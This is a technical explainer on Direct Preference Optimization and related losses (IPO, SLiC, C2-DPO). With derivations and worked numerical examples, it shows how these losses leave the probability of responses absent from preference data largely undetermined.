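# What DPO-style training leaves undetermined about responses missing from preference data

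## What does Direct Preference Optimization learn from a pair of responses?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then shifts the language model's probabilities in favour of the picked responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences. By 2024, projects including Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo had adopted DPO, according to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024).

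The theory treats a language model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of response y given prompt x is π(y|x). A response is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The reference model stays fixed while the policy changes.

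A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, the preferred one (y_w, for "win") and the rejected one (y_l, for "lose"). Developers collect such pairs because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. One of the datasets Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, contains 170,000 dialogues. Each ends with two machine-written responses and a label marking the one a human preferred. The label doesn't show how good either response was or how much they differed in quality.

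### From comparisons to a reward

Turning such labels into something that training can maximise takes a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a single score, here the reward r(x,y), and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

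The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the response with the lower reward is still preferred about 27% of the time, and with a gap of 3, less than 5% of the time.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards. Giving each response a single score also rules out some patterns of preference. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that some preferences with a consistent order don't fit either. This limitation of DPO is separate from the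 problem of missing responses, which arises even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

RLHF uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the preference pairs, and then train the policy by reinforcement learning to

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E denotes the average over responses that the policy itself produces. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

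KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The divergence is a sum over every possible response, including those that nobody has compared, whereas DPO's loss is computed only on the compared responses.

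### How DPO removes the reward model

The derivation of DPO begins with the fact that this objective has an exact solution. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

−β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))].

The denominator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), makes it one:

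π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

With this definition, the objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β · log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled to sum to 1.

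Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79. The best policy therefore gives A 18%, B 29% and C 53%. Halving β would weaken the penalty for departing from the reference model and raise C's probability to 80%.

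For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), since the sum covers every string that the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels:

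P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β · log [π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β · log [π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

This expression contains no reward model and no Z. It predicts human choices from two sets of probabilities that a computer can read off directly, those of the policy and those of the reference model. What remains is ordinary statistical fitting: choose the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable. The DPO loss for one pair is accordingly

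−log σ(β · log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

The log-ratio of a response, log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), is positive if training has raised the response's probability and negative if training has lowered it. Multiplying it by β gives the implicit reward, r̂(x,y), which is the reward that a DPO-trained policy in effect assigns. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a weight of σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)). This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the implicit reward of y_w rises above that of y_l. At β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, an implicit-reward gap of 1 requires a log-ratio gap of 10, so the odds of y_w against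 y_l must grow about 22,000-fold. When each response is several hundred tokens long, small changes per token can add up to this increase.

Implicit rewards obey a constraint that ordinary rewards do not. By definition π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) is just π(y|x), and the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = 1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this condition selects exactly one member from each family of reward functions that differ only by a constant per prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Adding a constant c to every implicit reward would multiply every probability by exp(c/β), so the total stays at 1 only if c is zero. In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the true rewards minus log Z. The gaps between neighbours are still 1, but normalisation alone determines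 the absolute level.

Implicit rewards therefore cannot all rise together. Because probabilities must sum to one, any probability that one response loses must go to others, but this constraint doesn't determine which ones. Wills and colleagues point out that DPO compares changes relative to the reference model, so both responses in a pair can lose probability while the policy still ranks them correctly. In the example, B beats A by the right margin, yet B's own probability falls from 30% to 29% because C has gained so much. The response with the higher implicit reward may also be the less probable of the two, if the reference model strongly favoured the other.

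### One form for DPO, IPO and SLiC

Nothing in the argument about cancellation depends on the logarithm of the sigmoid. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the task as binary classification, in which the classifier must decide which of two responses won, and observe that any suitable convex loss from that field yields a preference-training method. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the same general form. Writing u for the difference between the two implicit rewards,

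u = β · log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

the loss is the average of g(u) over the preference pairs. Three choices of g cover the best-known methods.

| Method | g(u) | Loss at u = 0 | Loss at u = 1 | Loss at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO (squared error) | (u − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

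The columns show that the DPO loss always falls a little as the margin widens, the IPO loss rises once the margin exceeds its target, and the SLiC loss stops changing once the margin reaches 1.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) introduces Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to address labels that always go one way. If y_w wins every recorded comparison with y_l, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and DPO keeps widening the margin for any β. IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn competitor, which cannot exceed 1. In the paper's notation, the loss pulls the unscaled difference of log-ratios towards 1/(2τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Setting β = 2τ recovers (u − 1)² up to a constant factor.

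Only a later version of SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) fits the general form. The version that *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied to human feedback compares raw log-probabilities, with no reference model in the formula, and adds a second term that directly rewards the policy for giving probability to a chosen target text. That term depends on more than a difference between two responses. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) put log-ratios inside the hinge and dropped the second term after finding that it brought no significant improvement. From here on, "SLiC" means this later version.

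In all three losses, the policy enters g only through u, which involves only y_w and y_l. A preference pair therefore directly constrains only how the policy treats y_w relative to y_l, not how it treats missing responses.

### Unseen and thinly covered responses

Preference data can fall short in two ways that need different remedies. One is thin coverage, where a response appears in so few comparisons that chance can decide its labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1, a single comparison records the wrong winner 27% of the time. Even correct labels can overstate how much people agree. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three annotators will still all pick it in about half of cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that with many possible responses and little data, some responses will appear only once and may never win. Fisch and colleagues consider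 this normal for preference data, which usually contain one or at most a few annotations per pair, while the policy may have billions of parameters.

An unseen response is one that appears in no preference pair for its prompt. The loss has no term containing it, so there is no noisy label to correct. Ten more annotators for an existing pair would help if that pair had few labels, but they would add no data about a response outside it.

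Almost every possible response is unseen. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can form about 10^470 different strings of 100 tokens, and a dataset like Anthropic's, which attaches one pair to each dialogue, compares only two of them. Most of the others are gibberish that no sensible model would produce, so the raw count overstates the problem, but the pair also covers very little of the model's probability. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of one half, a particular 100-token response has a probability of about 10^−30. Two such responses are a negligible share of what the model might write, even when they come from the reference model itself. The exceptions are prompts with very short answers, such as yes-or-no questions, where a single pair can cover most of the plausible responses.

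Under this strict definition, even a close paraphrase of y_w counts as unseen. The same network parameters produce both texts, so training on y_w will usually change the paraphrase's probability too. The loss does not specify this change, which comes from the network and the training procedure.

Suppose annotators in the three-response example had compared only A and B. The policy that gives 18% to A, 29% to B and 53% to C would match their choices exactly, even if C were the worst of the three responses. What does minimising a DPO-style loss imply about a response that appears in none of its terms?

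## Which policies minimise the loss, and what do they leave open?

Minimising a DPO-style loss barely constrains the probability of an unseen response. If annotators have compared only A and B, the loss can fix at most the ratio of A's probability to B's, so an unseen response C can have almost any probability between 0 and 1. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *Contrastive Preference Learning* for a related method that learns control tasks from comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues adapted the argument to DPO, IPO and SLiC in their 2024 paper on overoptimization.

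### Comparisons as rows of a matrix

Number the possible responses to one prompt from 1 to K, and write ℓ for the column of their log-ratios. A comparison that response 1 won against response 2 becomes the row q = (1, −1, 0, …, 0). Multiplying this row by ℓ gives ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, and β times that difference is the margin that enters the loss. Stacking the rows for all comparisons produces a matrix Q, and the loss becomes

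Σᵢ g(β · qᵢℓ), where qᵢ is the i-th row of Q.

Rafailov and colleagues write this for all prompts at once, with one column for each combination of prompt and response. Each row involves only one prompt, so we can analyse one prompt at a time.

With DPO's choice of g, this is ordinary logistic regression. Q is the table of inputs, and the log-ratios are the coefficients. An unseen response has a column of zeros in Q, and no regression can estimate the coefficient of an input that is always zero.

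Let s be any column of K numbers in the null space of Q, meaning that Qs = 0. Replacing ℓ by ℓ + s changes none of the products qᵢℓ, so the loss stays the same whatever g is. Because the reference model is fixed, adding s to the log-ratios adds s to log π, which multiplies the probability of each response j by exp(s_j).

Multiplying a row with +1 for y_w and −1 for y_l by a column s gives the difference between the entries of s for those two responses. This is zero only if the entries are equal. So s qualifies only if it has equal entries for the two responses in every comparison, but its entry for an unseen response can be anything.

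Multiplying probabilities in this way usually spoils their sum. Proposition 1 of Rafailov and colleagues deals with that, under two conditions:

- **Null-space condition:** the null space of Q contains a non-zero column that is zero for every unseen response.
- **Missing-response condition:** every prompt has at least one response that is absent from the data.

The loss then has infinitely many minimisers that give probability to unseen responses. The proof starts from any minimiser and uses the null-space condition to lower the probability of some compared responses without changing the loss. If this doesn't raise the probability of other responses too much, the probabilities now sum to less than 1. Assigning the missing probability to an unseen response gives a proper policy, and the loss stays the same because the column for that response is all zeros. Varying the size of the reduction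 gives infinitely many such policies.

### One ordinary pair is enough

Rafailov and colleagues call the null-space condition the harder one to satisfy, and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. Their example has one prompt, three responses and two labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. Every policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability minimises the DPO loss. They list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as two solutions.

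The example depends on a reference model that gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, since the loss compares log-ratios. A policy can only approach (0, 0, 1), because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Hejna and colleagues give a version of the example that avoids this problem, in which (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have the same loss.

Any preference dataset meets the null-space condition, even one with a single ordinary pair, so the condition is much easier to meet than this discussion suggests. Every row of Q has one +1 and one −1, which cancel, so the null space always contains the column vector with 1 for every compared response and 0 for every unseen one. This means that multiplying the probabilities of all compared responses by the same factor never changes the loss. The two contradictory labels correspond to the rows (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which both give the equation s₁ = s₂,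 so deleting one of the labels doesn't change the null space.

Conflicting labels also make the reward gap at DPO's minimum finite. If y₁ won c₁ comparisons against y₂ and lost c₂, the DPO loss is lowest where the gap between their implicit rewards equals log(c₁/c₂). Hejna and colleagues derive the corresponding result for their own method. With one win each, the gap is zero. If y₁ never lost, the gap is infinite, and no policy that gives both responses nonzero probability can reach it. The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that a minimiser exists, so it needs restating in terms of limits for DPO with one-sided labels. IPO and SLiC reach zero loss on a single one-sided pair, so the proof covers them unchanged.

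Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the result more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Any minimiser of the DPO loss remains a minimiser if the probabilities of all compared responses are multiplied by a common factor and the remaining probability is spread over the unseen responses in any way. The factor can be any positive number that keeps the total probability of the compared responses below one.

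If the Bradley-Terry model is right and labels are unlimited, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is also in this set, but every other policy in the set has the same loss.

### Counting the free directions

The policy has more freedom than a single common factor allows whenever the comparisons fall into separate clusters. Suppose each response is a dot and each comparison is a line between two dots. Two responses are in the same group if a path of lines connects them, and an uncompared response is a group of its own. Let c be the number of groups.

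Each line forces two entries of a column in the null space to be equal, so all entries within a group must be the same. Entries can differ between groups, so the null space has c dimensions, one for each group's multiplying factor. Normalisation adds one equation relating these factors, which leaves c − 1 free directions.

For DPO and IPO this count is complete, provided that some policy reaches the minimum. Suppose two minimisers disagreed about the margin of some compared pair. Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 would give a third policy. Its loss would be lower than theirs, because the DPO and IPO losses are both strictly convex, meaning that the value at a midpoint is below the average of the values at the ends. No policy can have a lower loss than a minimiser, so all minimisers agree on the margin of every compared pair. They also agree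 on any two responses in the same group, because implicit-reward gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. For example, if the gap is 1 between responses 1 and 2 and 1 between responses 2 and 3, it is 2 between responses 1 and 3.

If only one pair among K responses has been compared, there are K − 1 groups and K − 2 free directions. Each further comparison removes one free direction if it joins two groups, and none if both responses are already in the same group. Fixing the whole policy for one prompt therefore takes at least K − 1 comparisons. There are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens, so no one could collect that many comparisons.

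Wills and colleagues show that, with unlimited labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin equals the true log-odds of the preference "almost surely", here meaning for the pairs that the data-collecting distribution can produce. Their result places no condition on other pairs, so the free directions remain even with unlimited labels.

Q can have a non-trivial null space even when the minimiser is unique. If comparisons link all K responses into one group, a column of ones still satisfies Qs = 0. But adding the same number to every log-probability and then normalising returns the original policy, so c − 1 is zero and there is only one minimiser.

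Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss, averaged over the whole data-collecting distribution, has exactly one minimiser if that distribution, the reference model and the policy all give positive probability to the same responses. Their appendix gives an example where this assumption fails and the minimiser is not unique. The reference model is uniform over three responses, but the data-collecting distribution produces only two of them. Every policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two responses minimises the loss.

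*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It gives an explicit formula for the IPO optimum only when the sampling distribution and reference model both give every response some probability. Otherwise, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), there are almost always too few constraints to determine a unique optimum.

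The loss can leave the policy undetermined even when no response is missing from the data. If a prompt has four possible responses and annotators compare 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, there are two groups and one free direction. The loss fixes the ratio within each pair, but responses 1 and 2 could together have 99% of the probability or 1%. One more comparison, between the pairs, would formally remove this freedom, but the result could be wrong. IPO sets the gap to +1 or −1 depending on which response won that comparison, so a mistaken label gives a definite value with the wrong sign.

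### Two policies with the same loss

A numerical example shows how far apart two minimisers can be. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Annotators have compared only responses 1 and 2, and they preferred response 1. With β = 1, the IPO loss is zero when the implicit reward of response 1 exceeds that of response 2 by exactly 1. Because the reference model gives both the same probability, this condition reduces to π₁/π₂ = e ≈ 2.72.

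Every solution has the form (0.731m, 0.269m, t, 1 − m − t), where m is the total probability of the compared pair and t is the probability of response 3. Two numbers, m and t, are free, which is one fewer than the number of groups (three). The table shows two solutions.

| Response | Reference | Policy P | Policy R | Implicit reward under P | Implicit reward under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preferred) | 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.0073 | 0.67 | −3.71 |
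| 2 (rejected) | 0.3 | 0.215 | 0.0027 | −0.33 | −4.71 |
| 3 (unseen) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.94 | −0.69 | 1.14 |
| 4 (unseen) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

R is P with the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 divided by 80 and the freed 0.79 added to the probability of response 3. Both policies have an IPO loss of zero, a DPO loss of 0.31 and a SLiC loss of zero. Yet P produces the preferred response more than half the time, and R produces it less than 1% of the time.

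The usual diagnostics would not distinguish P from R. Wills and colleagues study contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. Both policies score 100% on the only comparison in the data, but they differ on responses 1 and 3, which nobody compared. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P's implicit rewards imply that people would prefer response 1 about 80% of the time, while R's imply that they would prefer response 3 more than 99% of the time. Asking annotators to compare the two would rule out at least one of the policies, but would still leave response 4 unconstrained.

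Normalisation does cap an unseen response's implicit reward at β · log(1/π_ref(y|x)), because a probability cannot exceed 1. For response 3 the cap is 1.20, and R comes close to it. The cap is higher for responses that the reference model rarely produces. If the reference probability is 10^−30, which is plausible for a particular text of 100 tokens, the implicit reward can rise to 6.9 even at β = 0.1. There is no lower limit, because a policy can give an unseen response a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Unseen responses can therefore be overvalued or undervalued, and the algebra gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

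### What each loss fixes within a pair

The three losses leave the same things undetermined between groups, but differ in what they determine within a group. For two responses compared only with each other, the next table gives the implicit-reward gap between responses 1 and 2 that minimises each loss, depending on how often response 1 won.

| Comparisons won by response 1 | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
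| 50% | 0 | 0 | any gap from −1 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 100% | no finite gap | 1 | any gap of 1 or more |

DPO matches the log-odds of the observed share of wins. IPO's gap is twice that share minus one, so it lies between −1 and 1. Under SLiC, a one-sided label sets a minimum gap but no exact value. In the four-response example, the policy (0.79, 0.01, 0.15, 0.05) also has a SLiC loss of zero, though its IPO loss is above 11. One-sided labels under SLiC therefore rule out a region of policies but do not reduce the number of free directions.

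*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, even at zero IPO loss, the rejected response y_l stays more probable than the chosen response y_w if the reference model favoured y_l by a factor of more than exp(1/β). At β = 1, a factor of three is enough.

The exact value can also depend on which pairs annotators label. Fisch and colleagues consider n responses that have a consistent order and are equally likely under the reference model. If annotators label only neighbours in the order, IPO can meet every target, and the gap between the best and worst responses is n − 1 times the target for one pair. If they label every pair, the targets conflict, because IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, whether the two responses are neighbours or the best and the worst. The resulting compromise reduces the gap between best and worst to 2(n − 1)/n times the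 target. For ten responses, it falls from 9 to 1.8 times the target, even though the 36 additional labels are all consistent with the original nine. Both datasets link all ten responses and yield a unique minimiser, so a unique minimiser is not necessarily accurate.

### One-sided labels drive DPO's ratio to infinity

The bottom row of the table covers the most common case in practice, where each pair has one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues analyse the simplest version, with two responses, the first of which is always preferred. DPO's best policy gives the rejected response zero probability, however strong the penalty is. With a uniform reference model, IPO's best policy gives the preferred response a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1.

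They then trained small policies on three responses, with one label for each of the three pairs. The labels were consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when the penalty was strong. In both the two-way and three-way examples, the comparisons link all the available responses, so probability could not move to a response missing from the data.

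When a response is missing from the preference data, an infinite ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's no longer implies that the winner becomes probable. For example, with three responses, a uniform reference model, β = 1 and a single label preferring y₁ to y₂, the policy (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) produces the preferred response 90% of the time and has a DPO loss of 0.054. The policy (0.001, 0.000001, 0.998999) produces it only 0.1% of the time, yet its loss is 0.001, about 54 times lower. The loss here depends only on the odds of y₁ against y₂, which are 18 to 1 for the first policy and 1,000 to 1 for the second.

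One-sided labels can also leave more open than the count c − 1 suggests. Suppose y₁ beat y₂ and y₃ beat y₂, with no other comparisons. All three responses belong to one group, so the count gives no free directions. But the DPO loss approaches zero whenever y₂ becomes vanishingly improbable relative to both of the others, however probability is split between y₁ and y₃. The count is valid for DPO only if the loss attains its minimum, which requires that no group can be divided into two sets where one set wins every comparison between them.

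### Disjoint pairs and the role of β

Fisch and colleagues extend the one-pair case to a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one preference pair, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They ignore prompts, but the same reasoning applies to one prompt at a time. They prove in Proposition 1 that, for every minimiser of the DPO loss at any positive β, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, measured relative to the reference model, go to infinity in every pair. Since the pairs share no responses, training can adjust each margin without changing the others, and the loss on each pair keeps falling towards zero as its margin grows.

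Corollary 1 describes all the minimisers, assuming that the reference model gives every response some probability. A policy minimises the loss if the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and each preferred response keeps a probability above zero, however small. In a dataset of 30,000 disjoint pairs, a policy could give each preferred response a probability of one in a billion and each rejected response none. The preferred responses would together have 0.003% of the probability and responses outside the training data would have the rest, yet this policy would minimise the loss as well as one that always produces a preferred response.

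Proposition 1 of Rafailov and colleagues establishes that some minimisers give probability to unseen responses. Fisch and colleagues go further, showing that minimisers can at the same time give almost none to the responses that annotators preferred. Both results concern which policies minimise the loss. Whether training reaches one of the bad ones depends on the optimiser and the network.

The assumption of one parameter per response is the one that fits real language models least well. A network with shared parameters cannot reach every policy in the set, but sharing alone does not restore uniqueness. For small changes to a network's parameters, keeping the margin of one comparison fixed imposes one linear equation. The 170,000 comparisons in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection impose at most 170,000 equations, while a small language model may have a billion parameters, so at least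 999 million independent directions remain. Labels on this scale therefore cannot determine the parameters. Many of the remaining directions may have little or no effect on what the model writes, so their number does not measure how much its behaviour can vary.

Fisch and colleagues argue that β can slow DPO's approach to a degenerate policy but cannot change that limit. With a larger β, the loss flattens out after a smaller increase in the odds of y_w against y_l. Reducing the loss on one pair to 0.001 requires multiplying those odds by 1,000 at β = 1 and by 10^30 at β = 0.1.

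In IPO, β does affect which policies minimise the loss, but only by setting the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. A larger β moves this target ratio closer to the reference model's ratio but has no effect on the pair's total probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* criticises IPO because its loss keeps the ratio near its reference value without keeping either response's probability near its own. In the four-response example, raising β from 1 to 4 lowers the required ratio from 2.72 to 1.28. The policies (0.450, 0.350, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.0056, 0.0044, 0.94, 0.05) then both have zero loss, although the second still gives 94% of the probability to a response that nobody compared.

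## Why does the reference model not hold unseen responses in place?

In the four-response example, policies P and R have the same DPO loss, even though R gives 94% of its probability to a response nobody compared. This seems to conflict with DPO's derivation, which starts from the objective E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL term sums over every possible response, so it should penalize a policy that moves most of its probability to an unseen response. The KL divergence from the reference model is indeed larger for R (1.00) than for P (0.18).

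The penalty determines a single best policy only when every response has a fixed reward. DPO instead derives the rewards from the policy. Any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for its own implicit rewards, β · log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). P and R therefore each maximise the objective under their own implicit rewards, and the penalty rules out neither. In DPO, the penalty remains only in the formula for the implicit reward. The loss evaluates that formula only at y_w and y_l, so it never uses the reference probabilities of other responses.

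Applying the penalty directly to the policy would favor the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model among those with equal IPO loss. In the four-response example, the unique lowest-divergence policy with zero IPO loss is (0.419, 0.154, 0.320, 0.107), with a divergence of 0.065. It multiplies the reference probabilities of both unseen responses by the same factor, 1.07. For a language model, however, estimating the divergence requires sampling responses from the policy during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

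### A weaker penalty gives the same loss

The DPO loss doesn't even require a penalty on unseen responses. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, derive it from the objective

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · Σ_{y seen} π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum covers only the responses that appear in the preference data for that prompt. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one seen response to another must bring no gain. This requires r(x,y) − β · (log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + 1) to be the same for every seen response. Subtracting the expression for one seen response from that for another shows that their reward difference equals β times the difference of their log-ratios. DPO substitutes exactly this relation into the Bradley-Terry model, so the rest of the derivation goes through unchanged and ends in the same loss.

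The two objectives can still have very different optima. Take the earlier example with responses A, B and C, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, and suppose annotators compared only A and B.

| Response | Reference model | Optimum with penalty over all responses | Optimum with penalty over seen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (seen) | 50% | 18% | 2.5% |
| B (seen) | 30% | 29% | 4.1% |
| C (unseen) | 20% | 53% | 93.5% |

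In both optima, the implicit reward of B exceeds that of A by 1, so the DPO loss is the same. If C's reward were −1 instead of 2, C would have a probability of 5% under the full penalty and zero under the restricted one. C's reference probability doesn't affect the restricted optimum. If several unseen responses tied for the highest reward, the restricted objective wouldn't determine how they shared the remaining probability.

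Asadi and colleagues prove that, under the restricted objective, a seen response falls to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability whenever some unseen response has at least as high a reward. This bound comes from the term π · log(π/π_ref), which is negative when π is below π_ref and lowest at π = π_ref/e. The restricted objective therefore favors lowering the probability of seen responses to that level. The full KL divergence can't be negative, because the terms for the other responses offset any negative ones. Since so few responses are seen, Asadi and colleagues expect most prompts to have an unseen response with at least as high a reward, so they expect both the preferred and the rejected response to lose probability.

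This result describes the optimum of one objective, but it is a weaker explanation of what DPO does. Both optima in the table minimise the DPO loss equally well, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect training to end near the restricted one. The probabilities of A and B also both fall under the full penalty. Whatever the cause, the lost probability goes to other responses, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out.

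Asadi and colleagues also report evidence that β restrains the whole policy in practice. They trained Zephyr-7B with DPO at several values of β on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 64,000 prompts, then used 32 new responses to each test prompt to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. Larger values of β produced smaller divergences. They suggest that DPO gives a model little incentive to move probability to responses very unlike the seen ones. However, these divergences describe the models where training stopped, and we would expect the same pattern if β mainly slows training.

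### A second equation for each pair

Asadi and colleagues go on to treat DPO-style methods as classifiers that try to match a target probability p that y_w is the better response. Matching it exactly means

β · log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] = log [p/(1 − p)].

This is one equation for two unknown probabilities. IPO has a different number on the right-hand side, but it too supplies only one equation.

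Their method, Constrained Controlled DPO (C2-DPO), supplies another:

φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x)).

The function φ is either the logarithm, which keeps the product of the probabilities of y_w and y_l at its reference value, or the identity, which keeps their sum at its reference value. With either choice, increasing the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's raises the first and lowers the second, so the two can't fall together.

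In the four-response example, IPO requires a margin of 1. Adding the logarithmic constraint gives responses 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.495 and 0.182, which leaves 0.323 for the two unseen responses. Adding the identity constraint instead gives 0.439 and 0.161, which leaves 0.4. In both cases, nothing determines how the remainder is split between the unseen responses. A single pair among K responses leaves K − 2 free directions, and the constraint removes one of them, leaving K − 3. With four responses, this removes half of the freedom, but with 10^470 possible strings it removes a negligible part.

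The identity constraint is also weak when responses are long. If the compared pair has a total probability of about 10^−30, keeping that total fixed barely restricts the other responses, which had nearly all the probability to begin with. Asadi and colleagues note that, under this constraint, y_w can gain at most the reference probability of y_l. If the reference model made y_l a thousand times less probable than y_w, then y_w could rise by no more than 0.1%, and training would have to widen the margin almost entirely by lowering y_l. The logarithmic constraint splits any change in the margin equally between the two log-ratios, so y_w can rise more.

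In training, Asadi and colleagues replace the strict constraint with a penalty, λ times the squared violation. In the logarithmic version this is

λ · (log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] + log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])².

With λ set to 0.0002, the penalty adds only 0.02 to the loss if both log-ratios fall to −5, but it adds 2 if both fall to −50, which is about three times the DPO loss at the start of training. The penalty therefore has little effect on moderate joint declines and mainly discourages large ones.

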